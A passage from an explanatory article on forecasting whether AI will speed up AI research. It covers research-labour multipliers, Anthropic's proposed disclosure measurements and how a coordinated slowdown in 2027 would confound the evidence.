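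| Human researchers at leading companies | Still needed | One company could do without them, probably in 2027 |

The exponent β explains the second row. A single increase in research labour, however large, speeds up software progress only until ideas become hard enough to find to offset the extra labour. For the faster pace to last, AI's contribution has to keep growing. A multiplier still near 1.7 at the end of 2027 would therefore be some evidence for the loop, though the AI Futures Project expects a higher one.

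Most of these figures are company secrets. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their compute. The figures on AI's share of research and the division of compute would help most here. If experimental compute rises in step with AI's share of the research, that would support Tadepalli's explanation. If progress speeds up while experimental compute keeps growing at its old rate, compute can't be the only limit.

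The best evidence for testing the view of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan comes from outside the companies. They would be wrong about the limit if organisations started to change as fast as the models, for example if output per office worker jumped within a year of a model becoming able to do the work. They would be wrong about research if models began to do as well on open-ended work as on tasks with checkable answers.

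A deliberate slowdown would spoil several of these tests. Lifland and colleagues give dates that hold only if there is no slowdown, and Anthropic's chief executive has called for companies to pace the development of the most capable models. If companies agreed to limit their training runs in 2027, progress might slow along with compute, as Whitfill and colleagues predict, but the agreement could also restrict automated research. Forecasters would need figures on both compute and automated research to tell which had slowed progress.
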